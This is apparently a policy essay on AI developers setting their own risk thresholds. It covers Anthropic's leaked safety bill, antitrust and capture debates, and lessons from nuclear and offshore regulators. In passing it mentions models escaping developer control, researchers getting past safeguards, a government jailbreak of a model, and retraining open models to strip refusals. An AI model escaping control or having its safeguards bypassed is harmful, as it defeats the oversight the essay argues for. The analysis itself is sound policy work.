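According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the other main terms, which were often weaker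 than what Anthropic had recommended in June.

| | Anthropic's June framework | The leaked bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Published standards, perhaps licences, and random assignment in some cases | Evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department can't set standards |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 |
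| Blocking a model | Several options, including an agency acting on an evaluator's findings | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which gives no special weight to its view or the evaluators' |

The draft bill would require the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim does credit the bill with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research.

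*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't limit regulation. He defended a high standard for blocking models as protection against abuse of that power, but agreed that it couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He added that the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

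Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. That may be right, but the leaked bill doesn't look like an attempt to price out rivals, which is the motive Sacks had in mind. A company trying to do that would want audits to be expensive. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that under the bill, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Small developers could afford those too. The draft fits Stigler's broader theory, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit, much better than it fits a plan to raise rivals' costs.

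Anthropic also had reason to fear the government, because export controls had briefly forced it to take two of its best models offline earlier in 2026. A company with that experience might want to make it hard for the government to block models even if it cared a great deal about safety.

### A lawsuit over slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) summarises their argument that this was an illegal agreement among competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

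In his essay, Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin the work. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since American courts don't usually treat similar behaviour as proof of a conspiracy. Public statements of support for an idea may not be enough to prove one.

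The suit describes a cartel, in which companies jointly offer customers less. Raising rivals' costs instead harms competitors. If the four companies alone slowed down, developers outside the agreement would have a chance to catch up.

American law also treats private agreements between companies differently from joint lobbying, largely because of *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). In that case, a small mining company accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union on wages that less mechanised mines couldn't afford, and of lobbying the government to raise the minimum wage for some coal suppliers. The Supreme Court held that the private agreement could be illegal, but that companies may lobby together even if they intend to eliminate competition. An AI company that persuades Congress to adopt its thresholds is therefore fairly safe from antitrust claims, even if this harms its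 rivals. The subscribers accept this distinction, and don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

The case could still affect how developers set thresholds. If every company promised to stop at a shared threshold, each would worry less about losing ground to a careless competitor. But if companies think such a promise would expose them to lawsuits, they have another reason to keep setting their own thresholds.

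### Evidence against the charge

Anthropic has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare small companies. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier proposal that exempted startups and small developers whose models posed little risk. In a footnote to its safety policy, Anthropic asks that whoever decides which developers must justify their models' safety avoid burdening small ones unnecessarily. Its June 2026 framework covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year researching it.

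Provos replies that these limits spare companies only until they become serious competitors. In the earlier example, a developer earning $490 million would pay nothing, but one earning $510 million would pay $50 million. A developer would have to earn $540 million to have as much left as it did at $490 million. The spending test could also cover a laboratory that hasn't earned anything yet. But $50 million is only 5 percent of a $1 billion research budget, and the price of computing power probably keeps out far more newcomers than safety rules would.

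Large developers have also often fought the rules that supposedly protect them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. More recently, Anthropic has disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If strict rules generally benefited incumbents, the three should be on the same side. But Anthropic may expect such rules to burden the other two more, since it already commissions outside reviews.

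CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report on laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. This supports part of the charge, because companies' own frameworks did become a model for the law. But a law that requires little more than published documents isn't much of a barrier to any developer.

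Companies that write strict thresholds usually bear the burden before their rivals do. Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters and OpenAI held back its largest training run before any law made their competitors do the same. Accepting that burden without knowing whether a law would follow suggests that the companies had reasons other than restricting rivals. But once a company has accepted it, the company has a stronger interest in imposing the same rule on others. Its early sacrifice is therefore better evidence about why it adopted the rule than about why it later wants the rule to become law.

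### Telling safety from exclusion

It is more useful to look at what a rule requires and whom it affects than to investigate motives, which is unlikely to settle the matter. A company that runs its models on its own servers will naturally think of safeguards that work there, just as Mistral naturally thinks of controls that its customers can install. Both may be sincere, because it is easy to believe that one's own way of doing business is the responsible one.

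A rule's effect on open-weight developers depends largely on whether it specifies a method or a result. If it requires filters and account bans, they can't comply even if their model is harmless. If it requires evidence that the model won't give attackers much help, at least one way to comply is to have a skilled team retrain the model before publication to remove its refusals and restore missing knowledge. If the altered model still fell well short of the threshold, the developer could release the weights. Otherwise, the rule would stop the release, but for a reason that also applies to every other developer that wants to publish its weights.

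Provos accuses Anthropic of emphasising its models' hacking skills when it wanted regulation, then playing them down when export controls took its models offline. Anthropic argued in the second case that less capable models could reproduce what researchers had found after getting past its safeguards. The two positions are compatible, because most of the findings were minor, known flaws, while Anthropic's claims about its best models concerned much harder ones. But a company that defends its own release by pointing to what other models can do should accept the same argument from an open-weight rival.

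A rule should also be able to prevent the harm that justifies it. Provos thinks restricting models helps only if attackers need access to a model and governments can control that access. For biology, he cites an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Of those who had mid-2025 AI models, 5.2 percent completed the main laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, far too few to rule out a substantial effect. The participants with AI also got further on some intermediate steps, and today's models are much better. The trial is a reason to keep testing before restricting open models, but it doesn't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

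Governments could also fund some compliance work through a levy proportional to revenue. If the two companies in the first example each spent $50 million on compliance, a levy raising the same $100 million total would cost the larger company about $97.6 million and the smaller one about $2.4 million. This would remove much of the advantage that a large company gets from a fixed cost. Developers would still need their own safety staff, though, and a levy wouldn't help open-weight developers if the rule gave them no way to comply. Anthropic's June framework suggests a common industry fund for evaluators but doesn't specify how much each company should pay.

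## What happened when energy regulators were separated from energy promotion

Like AI developers, some public bodies have had to judge the safety of something they wanted to succeed. Governments in the United States and Japan once made single public bodies responsible for both promoting an energy industry and protecting people from it. They later split three of these bodies, two of them after disasters. None of the three had shareholders, so if their safety decisions still favoured industry, private profit can't fully explain this kind of bias.

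### The US Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants, and also to license the plants and keep them safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over licensing and safety. According to the NRC's own history of the period, AEC officials wrote careful rules and openly admitted that accidents could happen, but saw the industry's growth as the more immediate need. Safety was largely a matter of judgment, and the officials found it easier to assume that somebody would resolve the open safety questions than that companies would build reactors.

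In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit, despite the reservations of its own expert advisers, because it wanted to show that the technology worked. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. By then orders for ordinary reactors were surging. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Utilities complained bitterly about the delays.

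The AEC's handling of emergency cooling is the clearest example of promotion affecting safety. By 1967 it knew that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency supply failed, the molten core might break out of the containment building. It had little evidence that the emergency supply would work. It planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but moved money from that project to the breeder reactors it was promoting.

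In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. Utilities were pressing the agency to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. The AEC also decided to issue new cooling requirements before its task force had finished studying the problem.

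Public hearings on those requirements lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. The final rule made only small changes, although the NRC considers them important. So the AEC's engineering judgment may have been reasonable, but the agency had hidden inconvenient evidence, and fewer people believed its assurances afterward.

In the 1950s, congressional staff advised against creating a separate regulator, mainly because it would struggle to recruit qualified people. By 1974, a split had support both from critics of nuclear power, who wanted a regulator that didn't also promote it, and from President Nixon, who faced an energy crisis and wanted an agency that could speed up licensing. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October, and both new agencies opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

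In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), Ford's budget office described the separation as one of the law's three main purposes. It expected the new research and development agency to have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees, and the NRC to have about $140 million and 1,900 employees. The regulator would have 3 percent of the combined budget but 21 percent of the staff. Inside the AEC, safety had competed for money with far more expensive programmes. The NRC also got its own office for safety research, whose funds the promoters of breeder reactors could no longer divert.

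The NRC's five commissioners had the final decision on safety, but a presidential commission concluded in 1979 that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the agency. In March of that year, about half of a reactor core had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC accepts that the accident revealed a need for new approaches to regulation.

In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year and check it for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense, and that it seemed to require absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant.

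Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without weighing the downsides of caution. He noted that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Slow growth in electricity demand, high construction costs and cheap gas also discouraged utilities from building, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the NRC was too cautious. But a safety regulator has a reason to be too careful, because people blame it for accidents far more readily than for plants that nobody builds.

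The government has since moved the NRC part of the way back towards promotion. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would be efficient and wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, which still falls short of a duty to promote it. Trump's order went further, setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The month after the order, he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had given no cause. Trump also told the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, to approve some test reactors itself, so an agency that promotes nuclear energy again judges the safety of those reactors.

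### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and inspected their rigs. A presidential commission later found that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (*Blame to go around*, Safety+Health). Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (*Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, ENR).

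Companies moved into much deeper water over two decades while the agency's funding stayed flat, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. By 2010 about 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Studies prepared for the agency had repeatedly warned about blowout preventers, the equipment meant to seal a well in an emergency. In the early 2000s the Interior Department gave companies new royalty relief but imposed few new safety standards. Since the early 1990s the agency had considered requiring companies to run formal safety management systems, but it left them voluntary.

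The agency was already partly separated internally. The revenue staff worked mainly from Colorado under their own associate director, and another associate director, who reported to the same director, ran the offshore programme. But the offshore programme handled both leasing and safety.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil then poured into the Gulf. In its January 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that government had been complacent, and called for changes to give regulators political autonomy and technical expertise.

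Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had ordered the agency's breakup within a month of the explosion. The Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* shows that he moved revenue collection to an office under a different assistant secretary. Leasing and safety became separate bureaus in 2011, but both still reported to the same assistant secretary. The co-chairs had objected to this arrangement when they published the commission's report. They wanted an independent safety agency within the department, with fees on oil leases to pay for regulation.

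Critics first accused the new regulators of being too cautious. The government halted deepwater drilling for several months and was slow to issue permits afterwards, which staff of the House Oversight Committee (2012) called a "permitorium". Some delay was reasonable because companies first had to show they could contain a deepwater blowout, and BP had needed 87 days to stop its own.

Later complaints were that the safety bureau was too weak. In 2019 it relaxed parts of a well control rule it had issued three years earlier. Current and former employees interviewed for E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill* described a demoralised bureau whose staff distrusted its leaders. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that the breakup did little to make the government less responsive to political pressure. As memories of the spill faded, public attention returned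 to energy costs.

The Interior Department has now reversed half of the breakup. In April 2026 it announced a plan to merge the leasing and safety bureaus and promised to keep all existing protections (*Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration*, 2026). The merger became final on 10 July. In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department complains of duplicated managers and computer systems. The order requires the new body's director to expand the inspection programme and report on this within a year, but the department also expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

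Democrats and environmentalists object that Interior's merger of its offshore energy agencies undoes key reforms (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Lawmakers asked Congress's auditors to examine whether the department was removing the "firewall" between development and safety (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent.

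The department defends the merger by arguing that operational failures by companies, not the old agency's structure, were the main root causes of the disaster. This is consistent with the immediate causes the commission identified, but the commission also wanted oversight to be fundamentally restructured. The department is keeping revenue collection separate to avoid future conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why a body responsible for leasing more seabed would have no similar conflict when it inspects the rigs.

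### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, parliament set up an independent commission that could demand documents. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the accident was "manmade" (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012).

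The commission found that NISA had told plant operators they needn't consider a station blackout, in which a plant loses its power supply, and had then asked them to write a report explaining why. NISA didn't respond to several requests for the evidence, so the commission had to use its legal powers to get it. In March 2011 the earthquake cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi and the tsunami flooded its generators.

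NISA was also lenient about earthquakes. The designers of TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant had assumed a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. After the government issued new guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to reassess their plants. TEPCO used 600 gal in an interim report and learned that the plant needed many reinforcements. The full reassessment was due in June 2009, but TEPCO postponed it to January 2016 on its own authority, and NISA let it do so. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had reinforced none of the three oldest reactors.

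Reinforcement might not have prevented the meltdowns, because the commission couldn't establish how much damage the earthquake did before the tsunami arrived. The failure to prepare for the tsunami is clearer. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, yet NISA ordered no specific protection.

The regulators had reason to defend their past assurances to the public that nuclear power was safe. A strict new rule would have implied that existing plants weren't safe enough, and it might also have helped campaigners who were suing to close them. In 1991 a panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, another government body, had left measures against severe accidents to the operators' "technical competency" and "expertise". Operators then installed emergency equipment that was less robust than the safety equipment they used in normal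 operation.

The commission wanted a new regulator that was independent of operators, politicians and the bodies that promoted nuclear power, and it wanted to stop staff from returning to those promotional bodies. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the Environment Ministry. Most of its first employees came from NISA. The law restricted their return to promotional ministries, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years.

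The new authority has been much stricter. Existing reactors had to meet new standards before they could restart, and by the end of 2025 only 14 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted. Lawsuits, local opposition and owners' decisions to retire old plants explain part of the low number. In 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga 2 reactor, because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. NISA had let plants run while similar doubts remained.

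But the old ministry still has influence. In 2022 the authority's staff acknowledged private discussions with METI about letting reactors run for longer. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for changes that moved the limit on reactors' operating life into a law under METI, though the authority kept the power to assess the safety of ageing reactors. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific knowledge justified the change.

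### Leadership, budget, staff and mandate

The table compares the three successor regulators on the features that were supposed to make them independent.

| | US nuclear regulator, from 1975 | US offshore safety bureau, 2011 to 2026 | Japanese nuclear regulator, from 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | Five commissioners who make the final decision | Own director, under the same assistant secretary as leasing | Five commissioners who make the final decision |
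| Budget | Own budget, including safety research | Own budget, within the department that leases seabed | Own budget, through the Environment Ministry |
| Staff | Inherited from the AEC's regulatory side | Mostly inherited from the old agency | Mostly inherited from NISA, with limits on returning to promotional ministries |
| Mandate | Safety, with a duty since 2024 not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily | Safety, environmental enforcement and conservation of oil and gas | Safety |

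Separate leadership probably mattered most, because it determined who settled disputes between safety and growth. In the offshore case, one assistant secretary could still settle them in favour of growth. The legal basis mattered too. Salazar created the offshore bureaus by order, so a successor could merge them the same way. Congress created the NRC by statute, so a president who wants to change it has to work through its commissioners and priorities or ask Congress for a new law.

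A separate budget stopped promoters from taking the NRC's research money. Staffing changes had less immediate effect because the same people often did the same work in a new agency. The Three Mile Island accident showed how long their habits could last. A safety mandate gives a regulator grounds to refuse, but politicians can rewrite it.

Japan's reform also kept reactors shut until the regulator approved them, so delay cost operators money, whereas TEPCO had gained from delay under NISA. This gave operators a strong reason to produce evidence, but a slow regulator could also keep safe plants closed.

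Three cases can't establish how much safety improves when governments separate regulation from promotion. Investigators examined two of them because of disasters, and we have no comparable set of combined agencies that avoided disaster. American nuclear companies also set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and the Interior Department tightened its drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon, so any improvement may not be due to separation alone. The evidence is better on how the combined agencies failed, because investigators found specific decisions by officials to delay, weaken or conceal safety work.

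Formal separation can also leave the important regulatory work with industry. In 1996 Congress removed promoting aviation from the main duties of the Federal Aviation Administration, but the agency kept delegating much of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees did a large share of that work on the 737 Max before its two crashes.

### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer that sets its own thresholds has less separation between promotion and regulation than the AEC had. The AEC wanted nuclear power to succeed, but utilities had to apply to it for licences, and its staff could refuse. The developer is both the applicant and the body that decides. Its position is closer to that of TEPCO, which postponed its own deadline, although TEPCO had a regulator that was supposed to object.

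AI developers face temptations similar to those the AEC and NISA faced. The AEC received bad test results while it was trying to speed up licensing, and a developer may receive them days before a launch. The AEC moved money from safety research to breeder reactors. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superhuman AI, but Fortune reported the next year that the team had never received it. NISA decided that operators needn't prepare for a blackout and then asked for the reasons. A developer does something similar if it sets a release date and then asks its staff for a safety argument.

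Since a developer also earns money from its decisions, its bias could well be stronger than that of the public bodies. But it also faces lawsuits and can lose customers after a disaster, risks that government officials usually don't face.

A developer could copy some of the reforms by giving its safety staff a protected budget and a separate chain of command. But the Minerals Management Service also had separate programmes, and they reported to the same director. A company's safety and product teams both answer to the chief executive or, at best, the board. Congress could have taken regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission without its consent, though the commission ended up supporting the split. Outsiders normally can't remove a safety team from a company's control, and management can undo a voluntary separation as easily as the Interior Department merged its bureaus.

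Moving the decision to government would give it to someone outside the developer, but it could recreate the conflict between regulating an industry and promoting it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. The center's official duties include guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American AI companies. This resembles NISA's position inside METI, although the center has no general power to license models. Anthropic's leaked bill would have made the Commerce Department responsible for asking a court to block a dangerous model. Giving that power to another part of government would avoid this conflict, though the new regulator would still face pressure from a president who wanted American companies to win.

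An independent regulator would also need people who understand the models. Congressional staff raised the same problem about nuclear power in the 1950s, and the Japanese commission blamed NISA's lack of expertise for its dependence on industry. The NRC could open with 1,900 employees because the AEC had spent 20 years training regulators. No government has a comparable AI workforce to transfer, and developers can pay far more. The UK AI Security Institute showed that governments can develop some of this expertise when it quickly built a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a new agency without enough experts would have to rely on the developers' own tests.

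A government could reduce the expertise it needs by setting the goal and leaving the method to companies. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a ten-year review, contrasts this "objective-driven" regulation with a "homework style", in which the regulator sets tasks and treats an operator that completes them as safe. For AI, a regulator could set the capability threshold and the level of risk it would tolerate, and let developers choose their safeguards. The regulator would then have to judge whether those safeguards met the goal, which is harder for AI than for a reactor because a nuclear regulator can test pipes and pumps against known physical limits.

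## Is self-setting a temporary necessity or a lasting lack of legitimacy?

AI developers set their own capability thresholds before any government did, and legislators have since had to decide how much of that job to leave to them. American nuclear regulation, by contrast, began inside government, so Congress could move it from one agency to another. Some people defend self-setting as a temporary step toward public rules. Others think companies never had the right to decide how much danger other people should face, and expect self-setting to last as long as it suits the companies.

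### Why developers went first

In 2023 only the leading companies had access to the most capable models before release, and most of the people who knew how to test them worked at those companies. Someone had to set the first thresholds, and METR described safety frameworks as a first step that concerned companies could take by themselves.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, was helping to refine the idea when he wrote *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that good frameworks could reduce the risk dramatically, and that even early ones like Anthropic's helped because they made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. He thought an enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk further, but it would be costly and hard to achieve, and he didn't want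 it to be the only option. He didn't regard frameworks as a substitute for regulation, and he expected them to make effective regulation easier.

Karnofsky made a similar case in *We're not ready* (2023), in which he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He saw frameworks as a compromise that people could accept even if they disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. He also hoped companies would try out safety practices that governments could later require. Voluntary practice would become the legal minimum if politicians wanted to act, and might be the best anyone could get if they didn't.

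The other main argument is that AI changes too fast for legislation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, gives examples in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers adjust their models almost weekly. Some early rules covered only models trained with a certain amount of computing power, and they would have missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier but got much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball also expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. He doubts that a central government regulator could keep up, and Gallagher reports that Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology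 that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

You can accept all this without trusting the companies. If the choice in 2023 was between flawed thresholds and none, the flawed ones at least gave outsiders a standard to hold companies to. For example, outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its limit on dishonesty only because xAI had published one.

Developers' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in setting thresholds, but it doesn't follow that they should have the final word. A drug company knows more about its new drug than any regulator does, and it still has to hand over its data and wait for a decision. The need to update thresholds quickly doesn't show that developers should have the final word either, because a legislature doesn't have to write technical thresholds into a statute. It can define the harm it wants to prevent and let an agency revise the thresholds every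 few months.

### Why good results may not be enough

Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, argued in 2023 that the core principles of these frameworks were wrong. He wanted companies to rename them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that they couldn't show it was sufficient to manage catastrophic risks. He also wanted each framework to say that governments shouldn't adopt it as public policy, whereas people who defend self-setting as a trial run see that adoption as the goal.

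The deeper objection is that the people exposed to the risk haven't consented to it. Suppose a company estimates that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, and decides that the benefits are worth it. Many of the people who would die in that pandemic never used the model, own no shares in the company and had no way to object. The objection holds even though the estimate might be right and a well-informed public might have made the same choice. Similarly, a factory owner who stores explosives next to a town doesn't get to decide alone how much is safe.

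Defenders of self-setting can reply that engineers also set the safety margins of bridges without a public vote, and that seems fine. But elected legislators give engineers that authority and can take it back. Before 2025, no legislature had given AI developers any such authority.

Critics also doubt that self-setting is temporary. Hermle and Leicht expected investors to reject costly safety commitments. According to Gallagher, they also predicted that companies would discard their frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment fits this prediction fairly well.

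Experience has also complicated the idea of a trial run. By 2026 Karnofsky had concluded that legislators are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. No legislature had come close to requiring a pause, or any specific and ambitious safeguard. If AI laws are made this way, each company has a reason to keep its own practices modest, because what it does voluntarily this year may become compulsory next year, though a company that wants to burden its rivals has a reason to do more.

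The two sides agree more than they seem to. Christiano never thought frameworks could replace regulation, and Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the problem to companies. Anthropic also favours having third parties decide in the long run. The two sides disagree about whether anything in the present arrangement will move these decisions outside the companies.

### Input and output legitimacy

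Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, studied the European Union, which makes rules for people who feel they have little influence over it. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he distinguished two reasons for accepting a decision. A decision has input legitimacy when the people it binds have a say in it, usually through elections. It has output legitimacy when it solves problems that they share and can't solve alone. He called these "government by the people" and "government for the people".

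Companies that set their own thresholds have little input legitimacy, so their defenders mostly appeal to output legitimacy. For Scharpf, this requires both good results and institutions that make it hard to abuse power. The second requirement is difficult to meet when the same company writes the rule and benefits from it.

Good results are also hard to recognise when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lax thresholds bring a 3 percent chance of catastrophe each year and strict ones 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe is

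0.97³ = 91 percent with lax thresholds, and 0.995³ = 98.5 percent with strict ones.

So we can infer almost nothing from three years without incident about which kind of threshold we have. To judge the thresholds, we would have to examine how companies chose them, and companies keep much of that information private.

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt later added a third kind, "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process is open and accountable. This is the kind that transparency laws can supply. They would help people judge a company's decision but not take part in making it.

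Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, studied rule-makers that lack the authority of a state, such as organisations that certify forestry or write accounting standards. In a 2008 article, she treated their legitimacy as a matter of acceptance. Such a regulator has authority only if the people it governs, and those on whose behalf it claims to govern, believe that it should. They may believe this because it has a proper legal basis, pursues just aims, does its job well, or represents the people affected.

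Different groups want different things, and Black pointed out that satisfying one may mean losing another's support. AI developers face this conflict constantly. Security officials and investors want a company to redact its risk reports, while outside researchers trust a redacted report less. A pause might reassure researchers and alarm investors. Black's account also explains why companies work to be seen as responsible, with public frameworks, outside reviewers and trustees. But a company could win wide acceptance it doesn't deserve, for a threshold that is much too high, especially if few people understand what the threshold means.

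### What the new laws leave to the company

Legislators in California and New York built their laws around the developers' own frameworks, which thus served as the trial run that Karnofsky hoped for. California's law includes a finding that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough.

California and New York both define the harm themselves. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers much the same catastrophes as Anthropic's leaked bill, with the same cutoffs of 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition as California's law.

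The developer decides how to translate that harm into a capability threshold. In both states, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe how it defines "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Neither law specifies how likely a catastrophe has to be before a model counts as dangerous. Neither requires a developer to hold back a model that has crossed a threshold, unless the developer promised to.

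| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts |
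| Power to add requirements | The legislature would have to act | A new state office can require more reporting and publication |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's law, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers. The law does not require a similar review of whether the companies' thresholds are adequate.

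New York came closer to setting a limit in law. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law is closer to California's and has no such ban. Hochul had a point, since "unreasonable" is as vague as anything in the companies' frameworks. But courts could have clarified over time which risks were unreasonable, and the companies will now make that judgment themselves.

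California's bill also changed on its way through the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. When an elected legislature consents to leaving thresholds to companies, the thresholds gain some of the input legitimacy they lacked in 2023, but less if the companies helped to persuade it. California also has only about half a percent of the world's population, and the rest of the people at risk had no vote.

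In July 2026, Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the audits begin in January 2028 at the earliest, and that auditors must see unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer still writes its own framework, and the auditors will check whether it substantially complied with the law's framework requirements.

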